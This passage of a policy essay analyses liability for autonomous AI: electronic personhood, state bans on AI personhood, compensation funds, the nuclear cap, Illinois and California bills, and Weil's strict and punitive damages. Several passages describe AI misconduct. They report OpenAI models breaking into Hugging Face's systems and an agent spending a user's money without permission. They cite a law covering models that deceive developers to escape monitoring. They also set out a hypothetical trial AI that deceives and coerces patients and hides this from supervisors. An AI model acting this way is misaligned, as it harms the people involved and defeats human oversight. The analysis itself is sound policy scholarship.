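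Piercing the veil also requires someone behind the entity to hold liable. An ordinary company has people who direct it, but an AI agent may have nobody giving it instructions after its release. Someone would have to represent the agent in court and make sure it obeyed the judgment. Its creators could put money in an account for victims, but the agent might spend it before anyone sued. Courts can imprison or otherwise punish people who have no money, but these punishments mean little for software.

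A-corps would solve part of this problem because each would have a registered human owner. Legal personhood also need not be all or nothing, so a legislature could choose which rights and duties an electronic person has. For example, it could let victims sue a robot without letting the robot sue anyone, and could forbid owners to withdraw the robot's money while claims were outstanding. These rules would prevent some abuse, but they would not guarantee that the robot had enough money to pay claims in the first place.

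### The 2018 open letter

Some robotics experts also opposed electronic personhood. In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the European Commission not to create an electronic legal person (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The Commission was then drafting its strategy on AI and robotics, and Nevejans warned in a message published by SIDO Lyon (2018) that the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed the letter by mid-April (Euronews, 2018), and UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* later reported 220 signatories.

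The letter called the proposal "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports that it also accused Parliament of having only "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots were and how far they could teach themselves. That complaint looks weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face's systems, which supports Parliament's view that machines may behave unpredictably. But OpenAI had chosen to reduce the safeguards, so the incident gives no reason to think that only the machine could be held responsible.

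The signatories also argued that a robot could not have the same kind of legal status as a company, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it. This is a good objection to the memberless companies described by Bayern, but a weaker one to A-corps, which would have human owners. The signatories thought the concept of a legal person did not fit robots, whereas Wagner thinks the law could make it fit but should not, because of the effect on manufacturers. Wagner's argument is stronger, because legislatures have created many unusual legal persons and could create another.

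Fortune (2016) reported that the VDMA, an association that represents German machine makers such as Siemens and Kuka, had called the draft resolution too complicated and too early. The VDMA's objection is only weak evidence that personhood would not protect manufacturers, because the draft also contained new obligations that they had reason to dislike.

### Personhood that grows with autonomy

Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, objects to one way of granting personhood. Her *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024) treats personhood as a matter of degree, with two axes. The first is the number and quality of a system's legal rights and obligations. The second is how far the system has the characteristics that courts might require of a legal person, usually autonomy, awareness and the capacity to act intentionally.

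Most proposals assume that more autonomous systems should have more rights and duties. Banteka considers this a mistake because it could shield developers, users and companies from liability for what the most autonomous systems do. A forum post, *Examining Batenka's [sic] Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, quotes parts of her chapter and works out how developers would respond.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to disable the local power grid, and the user does so. On the usual scale of autonomy, the chatbot ranks too low to be a legal person, so its developer may be liable. Now suppose a more autonomous system disables the grid on its own initiative. That system counts as a legal person, which protects its developer. A developer would therefore prefer to release the more autonomous system, and would have little financial reason to test it carefully first.

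Electronic personhood would be an autonomy-conditional shield, protecting developers only when their systems count as autonomous. Whether it rewards giving up control depends on how courts measure autonomy. If a system can qualify by planning its own work, its developer can have the shield while still supervising the system and being able to stop it. But if courts treat supervision as evidence that a system is not autonomous, the developer must give up supervision to get the shield. Courts applying the European Parliament's 2017 definition, under which an autonomous robot acts independently of external control, would be more likely to take the second approach.

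Banteka proposes inverting the scale, so that the more autonomous, aware or intentional a system is, the narrower "the bundle of rights and obligations" it would have. The developer of the system that disables the grid on its own would then remain liable. In the numerical example, full liability makes the controllable version cheaper, so the developer of a highly autonomous system would keep the control features.

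The inverted scale is less convincing for less autonomous systems. On the forum post's reading, the chatbot's developer would not be liable for its advice, an exemption meant to encourage innovation. But a chatbot can advise many people, and may do as much harm as a more autonomous system. A developer whose system fell just below the threshold for liability would also have no financial reason to pay for control. Autonomy is the wrong measure here, because it is not the same as a lack of controllability. It would be safer to keep Banteka's proposed liability for developers of autonomous systems and drop any protection for developers of other systems.

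Supporters of the usual scale could reply that making people pay for harm they could not prevent achieves little, as Arbel and colleagues argue in defending limited liability for owners. But a developer can still test a system for longer or decide not to release it.

The forum post also raises problems for the inverted scale. It may be impossible to recall or shut down a system that has escaped its developer's control, and it is unclear whether the developer should pay for everything the system does from then on. The post suggests that the system might take more risks if it knew its developer would pay. This could happen, although an escaped system might not care what its developer pays. Unlimited future liability gives the developer a strong reason not to release a system it cannot recall, but the incentive runs out once the expected damages exceed the company's assets.

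In other cases victims may have nobody to sue, because the developer is bankrupt, dead or unknown, or because another AI created the system. These are serious gaps in compensation, but they would exist under any rule that relies on suing the developer. A legislature could fill them by allowing claims against the system's own assets when victims cannot find a solvent developer. It would also have to preserve the claim against the developer in case a solvent one was found later. Otherwise developers would have a reason to release systems anonymously.

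The post's last objection is moral. If an AI system could suffer, it would be wrong to deny it legal protection merely because it was autonomous, and a system with no prospect of rights might have less reason to respect the law. This objection holds against the inverted scale as long as the scale combines protection for the system with protection for the developer. The two can be separated, because a law against cruelty to an AI system need not change who pays for the damage the system does.

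### What became of the European proposal

European institutions moved towards Wagner's position. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, which concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group thought existing persons or companies were generally responsible for the risks behind any harm, and that where they were not, new laws directed at individuals would be better than a new kind of legal person. It also warned that an electronic person would need its own assets to make its liability meaningful. Those assets would in effect cap the victim's claim, and victims would then try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the machine.

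Parliament abandoned the idea in a resolution of October 2020. Members said that harm involving AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, and that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality. They proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, who could not defend themselves by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The proposal capped this liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property, but it stated these limits openly, as Wagner had recommended.

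The Commission did not take up this proposal either. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, dealt with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These rules would have helped victims prove their cases against people and companies without creating an electronic person. The Commission withdrew the directive in 2025, leaving victims to rely on the new product liability directive and the member states' own laws. Some of the difficulties of proof that had made personhood attractive to its supporters therefore remained, though the withdrawal did not revive the idea.

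### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have gone further and banned AI personhood, starting with Idaho in 2022. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". A 2024 Utah law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise the personhood of AI and many other things. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their 2023 bill and passed only a general definition of "person", although the state sometimes appears on lists of those with bans.

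Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The largest recorded vote on the bill was 93 to 2 in favor, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but the bill stalled in the state Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). An Ohio bill was still in committee in April, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri introduced bills that list the same 11 kinds of non-person and copy definitions from Utah's law.

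Liability was not always the main concern. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river, and its sponsor described it as a response to an anti-development agenda. In Tennessee, the sponsors' complaints included the appointment of robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, came closest to Wagner's argument when he said that the bill would prevent the use of AI to "avoid accountability", as quoted in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026).

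A ban on personhood prevents a company from naming its own AI system as the party that must pay, but a victim must still prove negligence or a defect to hold the company liable, and a developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) recommends treating AI as a tool and reaffirming that ordinary product liability applies to it. Courts would then at least know where to look for a defendant, although proving a defect would still be difficult.

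Ohio's bill deals with liability more directly. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) explains that the bill would prohibit AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. The bill also has a clause on piercing the corporate veil. Accounts of who would pay instead differ in emphasis. Signal Ohio describes developers as responsible for any direct or indirect harm, while Strohacker's official summary refers to the liability of users. The difference matters to Wagner's argument because a law that made users pay for accidents only developers could prevent would shield developers nearly as well as electronic personhood.

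Most of the bans also leave a gap for companies run by software. An LLC is already a legal person, so an AI system that controls one has little need to become a person itself. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, a legal scholar who argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies. The same conflict could equally be a reason to regulate the companies. Ohio's ban on AI systems leading a business would close much of this gap, and would also rule out A-corps with AI managers.

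The main criticism of the bans is that they settle the question too early. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes practical reasons for personhood, such as accountability and efficient administration, from moral ones, such as a system's own worth. It finds that neither kind is sufficient yet, but leaves open that one could become so. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws and bills it examined has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It proposes that bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review.

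Supporters can point out that the bans are ordinary statutes, which a legislature can repeal at any time. But repeal takes time and votes, and legislators may have little reason to revisit a law that nobody is complaining about. Until it is repealed, Utah's law also restricts what the state's courts may decide. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged the law as a violation of the separation of powers.

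An expiry date on the ban would do little harm to victims if the law made clear that developers remained liable afterward. Even if an AI system were found to be conscious, its developer could remain liable for harm the system caused. Employers are liable for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, even though employees are conscious and have full legal rights.

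## The case for compensation funds, caps and safe harbours

Wagner objected that electronic personhood would cap liability without any debate about the cap. Others argue openly for limits on liability. Some would pay victims from a fund, some would cap what a company can owe, and some would offer a "safe harbour", meaning immunity for companies that meet certain safety conditions. Much of their case is that lawsuits can serve victims badly.

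In February 2025, an experimental OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. Few people would sue over that amount, and the reporter might have lost because he had logged the agent into his own grocery account. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, points out that in four American states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% at fault can recover nothing. A no-fault fund would only have to check that the harm happened and fell into a category it covered.

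Car accidents illustrate Shavell's point that lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver money. Legal fees take 45 cents of every dollar spent on American car accident cases, while the overheads of a true no-fault system take about seven cents, according to studies cited by Abraham and Rabin (2019) in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*.

Limits on liability would let companies predict their costs and include them in their prices. This matters most for a useful technology that might disappear if one verdict could ruin its maker. Such fears led Congress to limit lawsuits over nuclear power in 1957 and vaccines in 1986. Supporters of limits would leave safety mainly to regulators. Where regulation is weak, a fund may encourage carelessness, and Haykel warns that it could lead developers to spend too little on safety research.

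### Who pays into the fund

A fund need not weaken a developer's incentives if the developer repays what its own accidents cost. Abraham and Rabin designed a scheme like this for highly automated vehicles, which do not need a human ready to take over. It would start once these vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles in the United States. Manufacturers would pay for almost every bodily injury arising from the operation of their vehicles, whether or not the vehicle was defective. In exchange, victims would lose the right to sue the manufacturer, except for punitive damages where state law allows them.

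Victims would have their medical expenses covered without limit, apart from small co-payments, and would receive up to $1 million for lost wages and up to $500,000 for lasting injuries. The family of someone killed would receive up to $1 million. Abraham and Rabin call these figures a compromise between compensation, incentives and what is politically feasible. The limit for deaths looks low, given that the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses its own rules. But manufacturers would pay for many accidents in which victims currently cannot prove a defect, so their total bill might still rise.

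Abraham and Rabin, like Wagner, would make manufacturers pay because owners cannot control how a self-driving car drives. They also want to encourage research. Suppose that cars avoid collisions by exchanging radio messages, and one car's radio fails. The other car's manufacturer would have to compensate that car's passengers even though its radio worked, so the manufacturer would have a reason to find ways of avoiding cars whose radios have failed. The scheme also doesn't reward manufacturers for making cars autonomous, because they become responsible for more accidents once their cars no longer need a driver.

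How the fund raises its money is crucial. Abraham and Rabin would charge manufacturers by market share at first, and later by how often and how severely each one's vehicles injured people. In the earlier example, version C's control features cost $10 million and cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. Suppose a fund paid the full $2 billion after an accident. The table shows how much those features would reduce the developer's expected payments to the fund.

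| How the fund gets its money back | Saving from keeping control | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| The developer repays the cost of its own accidents | $40 million | C, by $30 million |
| All developers share the cost by market share, and this one has 30% | $12 million | C, by $2 million |
| All developers share the cost by market share, and this one has 10% | $4 million | U, by $6 million |
| A flat levy on each product, or general taxes | Nothing | U, by $10 million |

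Charging by market share preserves enough of the incentive only for a developer with more than a quarter of the market. A flat levy, like the tax on each dose that finances the American vaccine programme, preserves none of it. Abraham and Rabin's later method should work well for cars, which crash often enough to show which manufacturers make the more dangerous ones. A catastrophic AI accident may never have happened before, so past payouts would not distinguish C from U. The fund would have to bill the developer after the accident, and the developer might be unable to pay.

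The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Haykel describes, compensates victims when whoever caused a spill cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from the responsible party. A similar fund for AI could pay victims quickly while leaving the developer liable. It would still need to identify the developer, but it could afford a longer investigation than most victims could.

Joining a fund would probably have to be compulsory. Haykel expects the developers with the safest systems to stay out of a voluntary fund to avoid subsidising the others. Abraham and Rabin worry that a manufacturer facing many lawsuits over a dangerous design might enter its later models in the scheme to save on legal costs, instead of redesigning them.

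### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known American example of a liability cap for a dangerous new technology. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the possible damage. Congress originally promised government money on top of the private insurance, but in 1975 it began replacing this money with a pool the industry paid for. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

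For a large commercial reactor, the Act now works as follows:

1. The owner buys $500 million of liability insurance for the site. This policy also covers suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so victims do not have to work out which company made the mistake.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country contribute. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, with a possible 5% surcharge, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. Insurers call these payments retrospective premiums, because they fall due only after an accident.
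3. When the insurance and the pool are exhausted, at about $16 billion, the industry's liability ends.
4. Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation beyond that point, but victims have no guarantee of receiving it.

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident "extraordinary", defendants must also give up most of their usual defences, so victims need not prove negligence.

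The Act's largest test came in 1979, when a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers opened a local office within days and gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all from the first layer of insurance. The other reactor owners contributed nothing, and their pool has never had to pay for an accident. The commission decided that the accident was not extraordinary in the legal sense, and lawsuits over its health effects lasted until 2003. The Act thus delivered emergency money quickly, but people with disputed illnesses still faced a long fight in court.

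The cap is a subsidy because owners do not pay for damage above it. Economists disagree about its size. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, or less than 1% of the cost of generating the electricity. The result depends heavily on the probability of the worst accidents, which have been too rare for anyone to measure it. An estimate for AI would be at least as uncertain.

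Supporters of the pool argue that it makes reactor owners watch one another, because each must help pay for the others' accidents. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose ten developers agreed to share the cost of any accident equally. A developer that chose C would reduce its own expected payments by only $4 million, less than the control features cost. But its choice would save the other nine a total of $36 million, so they would have good reason to make the control features a condition of membership.

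American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to the pool. The companies founded the institute in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident and several years after the pool began. They had another strong motive, since a second accident might have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor. They were also mostly local monopolies, so they could show each other their methods without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods closely.

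Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objects that the nuclear cap came with detailed safety regulation. Commercial reactors in the United States need a federal licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. A legislature that copied the cap for AI without the licensing would give developers the protection without the obligations. Reactor owners also have much to lose besides damages. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and the damaged reactor never ran again. An AI developer has less to lose in this way, because its system usually still works after harming strangers.

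The objection would be weaker if AI regulation came to resemble nuclear regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and for the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes his comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

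### The Illinois immunity bill

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would give developers far more protection than the nuclear cap and ask for much less regulation in return. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the developer of a "frontier model" would owe nothing for certain catastrophes. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer would have to meet three conditions:

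- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol, and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report, summarising its risk assessments, when it released the model.

The developer could skip both publications if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as complying if it agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements, or if it gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

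The protocol has to describe how the developer will monitor a model it deploys itself and how it would respond to harm. But the immunity depends only on following the protocol before release, while controllability depends mostly on what happens afterwards. A developer could describe an excellent monitoring system, stop running it a month after release, and keep its immunity unless a court found this reckless.

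The immunity covers "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled this harm through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or its own conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human had committed it with intent, recklessness or negligence.

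For harm without such a weapon, the bill creates an autonomy-conditional shield. If a model destroys $2 billion of property on its own, its developer may be immune, but if a person meaningfully intervened in what the model did, ordinary liability law applies. The bill does not define meaningful intervention. On a literal reading, the developer would keep its immunity if nobody used an off-switch, but might lose it if an employee noticed the attack and stopped only part of it. The bill could therefore discourage the monitoring and human decisions that make an off-switch useful. By contrast, California's 2025 law on frontier AI lists serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight among the catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for.

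The exception for recklessness limits the harm the shield does. A court might find a developer reckless for releasing a powerful model it had no way to stop. But recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a known risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Oddly, the threshold also means that a developer could be fully liable for $900 million of damage but owe nothing for $1.1 billion.

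OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it, saying that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that for highly dangerous activities the law does not typically consider the defendant's state of mind. Lior was comparing the bill with strict liability, which current law may not apply to AI. But even under negligence, a more lenient standard, the bill could give a careless developer immunity.

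The bill never left its first committee. After three deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) page.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

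McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the duties in the Illinois law. From 2028, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and some cases in which a model, when it is not being tested, deceives its developer to escape monitoring. McDermott describes no immunity in return for these duties. The state attorney general enforces the law, and victims cannot sue under the law itself.

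SB 315 should make it harder for a developer to neglect its controls in secret, but its fines are too small to replace liability. The fine is $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In the worked example, the control features cost $10 million, so the state would have to penalise a developer at least four times before the fines matched that cost. The law also largely holds developers to their own frameworks, which may require less control than the public would want.

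### Immunity in exchange for certification

SB 3444 would let a developer qualify for immunity by publishing its own documents. The original version of California's SB 813 would instead have required an outside expert to approve the system first. The state attorney general would have licensed private certifiers, and a company could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that one of them had certified the AI system at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, while independent experts could keep revising their standards.

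Exempting certified systems from liability could strengthen the incentive to keep control. If certifiers approved only version C in the worked example, C would cost its developer $10 million plus the certifier's fee, while U would still cost $60 million under strict liability. C's advantage would be close to $50 million, compared with $30 million under strict liability alone. But if certifiers approved both versions, C would cost $10 million and U nothing, apart from the fees. The incentive would therefore depend entirely on the certifiers' standards. Even with strict certifiers, the victims of C's remaining accidents would receive nothing from the developer.

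The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the standards would stay high. Certifiers would compete for developers' business and might be lenient to win it. The attorney general might lack the capacity to supervise them. The organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required.

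The committee also saw a danger in protecting the businesses that use AI. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts cars running it on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Since businesses would be liable only for intentional misconduct, they would have a reason not to investigate the systems they used.

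The committee's objections led the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A victim could overturn this presumption with evidence. By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either, and TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the plan lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Developers may indeed not volunteer for demanding inspections if they gain nothing from them. A legislature can solve this without granting immunity by making the inspections compulsory, as Illinois did with its audits.

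The version that became law on 9 September 2026 contains no immunity. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California will set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, but no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that meets the state's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can use a good audit in its defence, and a victim can still argue that the developer should have done more. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California had asked for when they opposed the original bill.

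A safe harbour can also depend on test results. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed protecting manufacturers from claims over a self-driving car's design if they warned buyers of the remaining risks and if tests before sale showed the car to be at least twice as safe as a conventional one. Abraham and Rabin consider this standard far too easy, since some forecasters expect automation to prevent 80% to 90% of accidents. Once a manufacturer had passed the test, liability would give it no reason to improve further. Abraham and Rabin compare the proposal to excusing a badly designed chainsaw guard because the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. A fixed standard for AI control would have the same weakness and would go out of date quickly.

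Narrower safe harbours would do less harm. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems and the systems make errors. Developers would have to publish detailed information about their systems and keep it up to date, and the professionals would be responsible for the results. A doctor can check an AI system's diagnosis but cannot retrain the system or add an off-switch, so the bill would still move some liability away from the party best able to prevent the error.

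Haykel also suggests limiting a developer's immunity to claims by its customers and others who had agreed to use the system. Customers, unlike strangers, can bargain for better controls. All the harm in the worked example falls on strangers, so this immunity would not change the developer's reasons for choosing C.

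## The case for keeping developers liable however autonomous the system

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who called the Illinois immunity bill indefensible, wants AI developers to pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful the developers were and however independently the systems acted. Developers and their customers keep most of the benefits of a more capable system, while strangers who never agreed to the risk bear much of the harm.

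Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability suits AI better than a tax. A government can tax carbon emissions because economists can estimate the harm from each tonne, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is hard to put a price in advance on a developer's decision to release a system, but victims should often be able to trace an accident to the system that caused it. The argument is weaker where a developer's poor records make accidents hard to trace.

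### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous systems

Under American negligence law, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that not building or releasing the system doesn't count as such a precaution. Under this rule, if nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe, a developer can release it and owe no damages to the people it harms.

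Strict liability would close this gap. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and create a foreseeable and serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks courts could put the training and release of unpredictable and uncontrollable AI systems in the same category, or that state legislatures could tell them to.

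Defining the category this way might give developers another reason to keep control, because a developer that could prove its system was controllable might persuade a court to apply negligence instead. In the earlier example, that would raise the advantage of the controllable version C over version U from $30 million to $50 million, but the victims of C's remaining accidents would receive nothing.

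### Charging developers for near misses

Strict liability cannot make a developer pay more than it has, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no working courts. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe, courts should charge the developer for that risk through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of damage, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

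Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). A victim's punitive damages are *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*), where:

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
- *CP* is this victim's own loss, and *CT* is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to compensate.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the one would halve the other, *EP* is 1.
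- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion, *CP*/*CT* is 1% and the last fraction is 1. Suppose instead that deception harmed only half the patients and a simple dosing error harmed the rest. Preventing deception would do more to prevent a catastrophe, so *EP* might be 1.5 for the deceived patients and 0.5 for the others. The deceived patients would receive $30 million each and the others $10 million each, and the total would still be $2 billion.

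A $2 billion award is too low if the smaller accident might never have happened. If the accident had only a one in ten chance of occurring, the award's expected cost to the developer is $200 million, a tenth of the risk the developer created. The formula corrects for this if *CT* is the loss a reasonable person would have expected before release, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million and would raise the award to $20 billion. But Weil suggests basing *CT* on the harm the system has actually done, which would keep the award at $2 billion.

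The correction works only if the developer can pay the larger award. Suppose the developer of C or U has $200 million in assets. A catastrophe that did $2 billion in harm would leave $1.8 billion unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is therefore $18 million for C and $54 million for U. To set punitive damages, a jury would divide the system's expected unpaid harm by the chance of a minor accident. The table assumes that the minor accident does little harm and that the developer would withdraw the system after it.

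| Chance of a minor accident | Expected cost of C | Expected cost of U | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 million | $60 million | C, by $30 million |
| 5% | $22 million | $16 million | U, by $6 million |
| None | $12 million | $6 million | U, by $6 million |

With a 50% chance, the awards are $36 million for C and $108 million for U. The developer can afford either one, so it faces the same costs as under full liability with unlimited assets. With a 5% chance, the awards are $360 million and $1.08 billion. The developer would lose its $200 million with either award, so the awards would give it no reason to prefer C.

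Weil accepts that the scheme would work badly if developers expected few such warnings, and that it could encourage them to eliminate the warnings without making a catastrophe much less likely. Developers might do this by giving up monitoring, since they will find fewer minor accidents if they do not look for them.

### Could a court award these damages?

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. No precedent bases punitive damages on a catastrophe that never happened. Weil argues that state courts could change these rules, but they could not easily do so for AI alone, so legislation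 is more likely. With a statute, developers would also know the liability rules before the first accident.

Estimating *N* would be difficult too. Weil suggests using evaluations to estimate whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. A tendency to resist shutdown would be further evidence of the risk, so a developer could reduce its punitive damages by making its system easier to stop. The jury would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known at release, not from the accident that followed.

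Experts could still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. If the jury in the clinical trial case put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any safety policy needs such an estimate, and that a regulator has to make one before release, with less information than a jury has after an accident.

### Manufacturer residual liability

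Weil's proposal concentrates on the developer, but users can cause accidents too. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose "manufacturer residual liability", a rule that gives both users and manufacturers a reason to prevent accidents. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both took due care, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect.

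Their model treats safety research as a lasting precaution, because a manufacturer keeps a safer algorithm once it has developed one. Let *r* be the manufacturer's spending on the robot, including safety research, and *A* combine the amount of use, the probability of an accident and the harm it would do. The expected cost of accidents is *A*/*r*, so doubling the spending halves it. Under the rule, a manufacturer whose operators and victims are careful pays *r* + *A*/*r*, which is lowest when *r* is the square root of *A*.

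Suppose spending $10 million on safety leaves $40 million in expected accident costs, for a total of $50 million. Spending $20 million would reduce the accident costs to $20 million and the total to $40 million. Spending $40 million would reduce the accident costs to $10 million but raise the total back to $50 million. Society does best when the manufacturer spends $20 million, and a manufacturer that has to pay for the accidents will choose that amount. If it owed nothing for accidents, it would spend as little on safety as it could.

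The main result is that the rule gives operators and victims the right incentive to take care and manufacturers the right incentive to invest in research. It also makes safer robots cheaper in a competitive market, because a manufacturer has to include expected damages in its price. Customers therefore do not need to understand the risks to prefer the safer robot.

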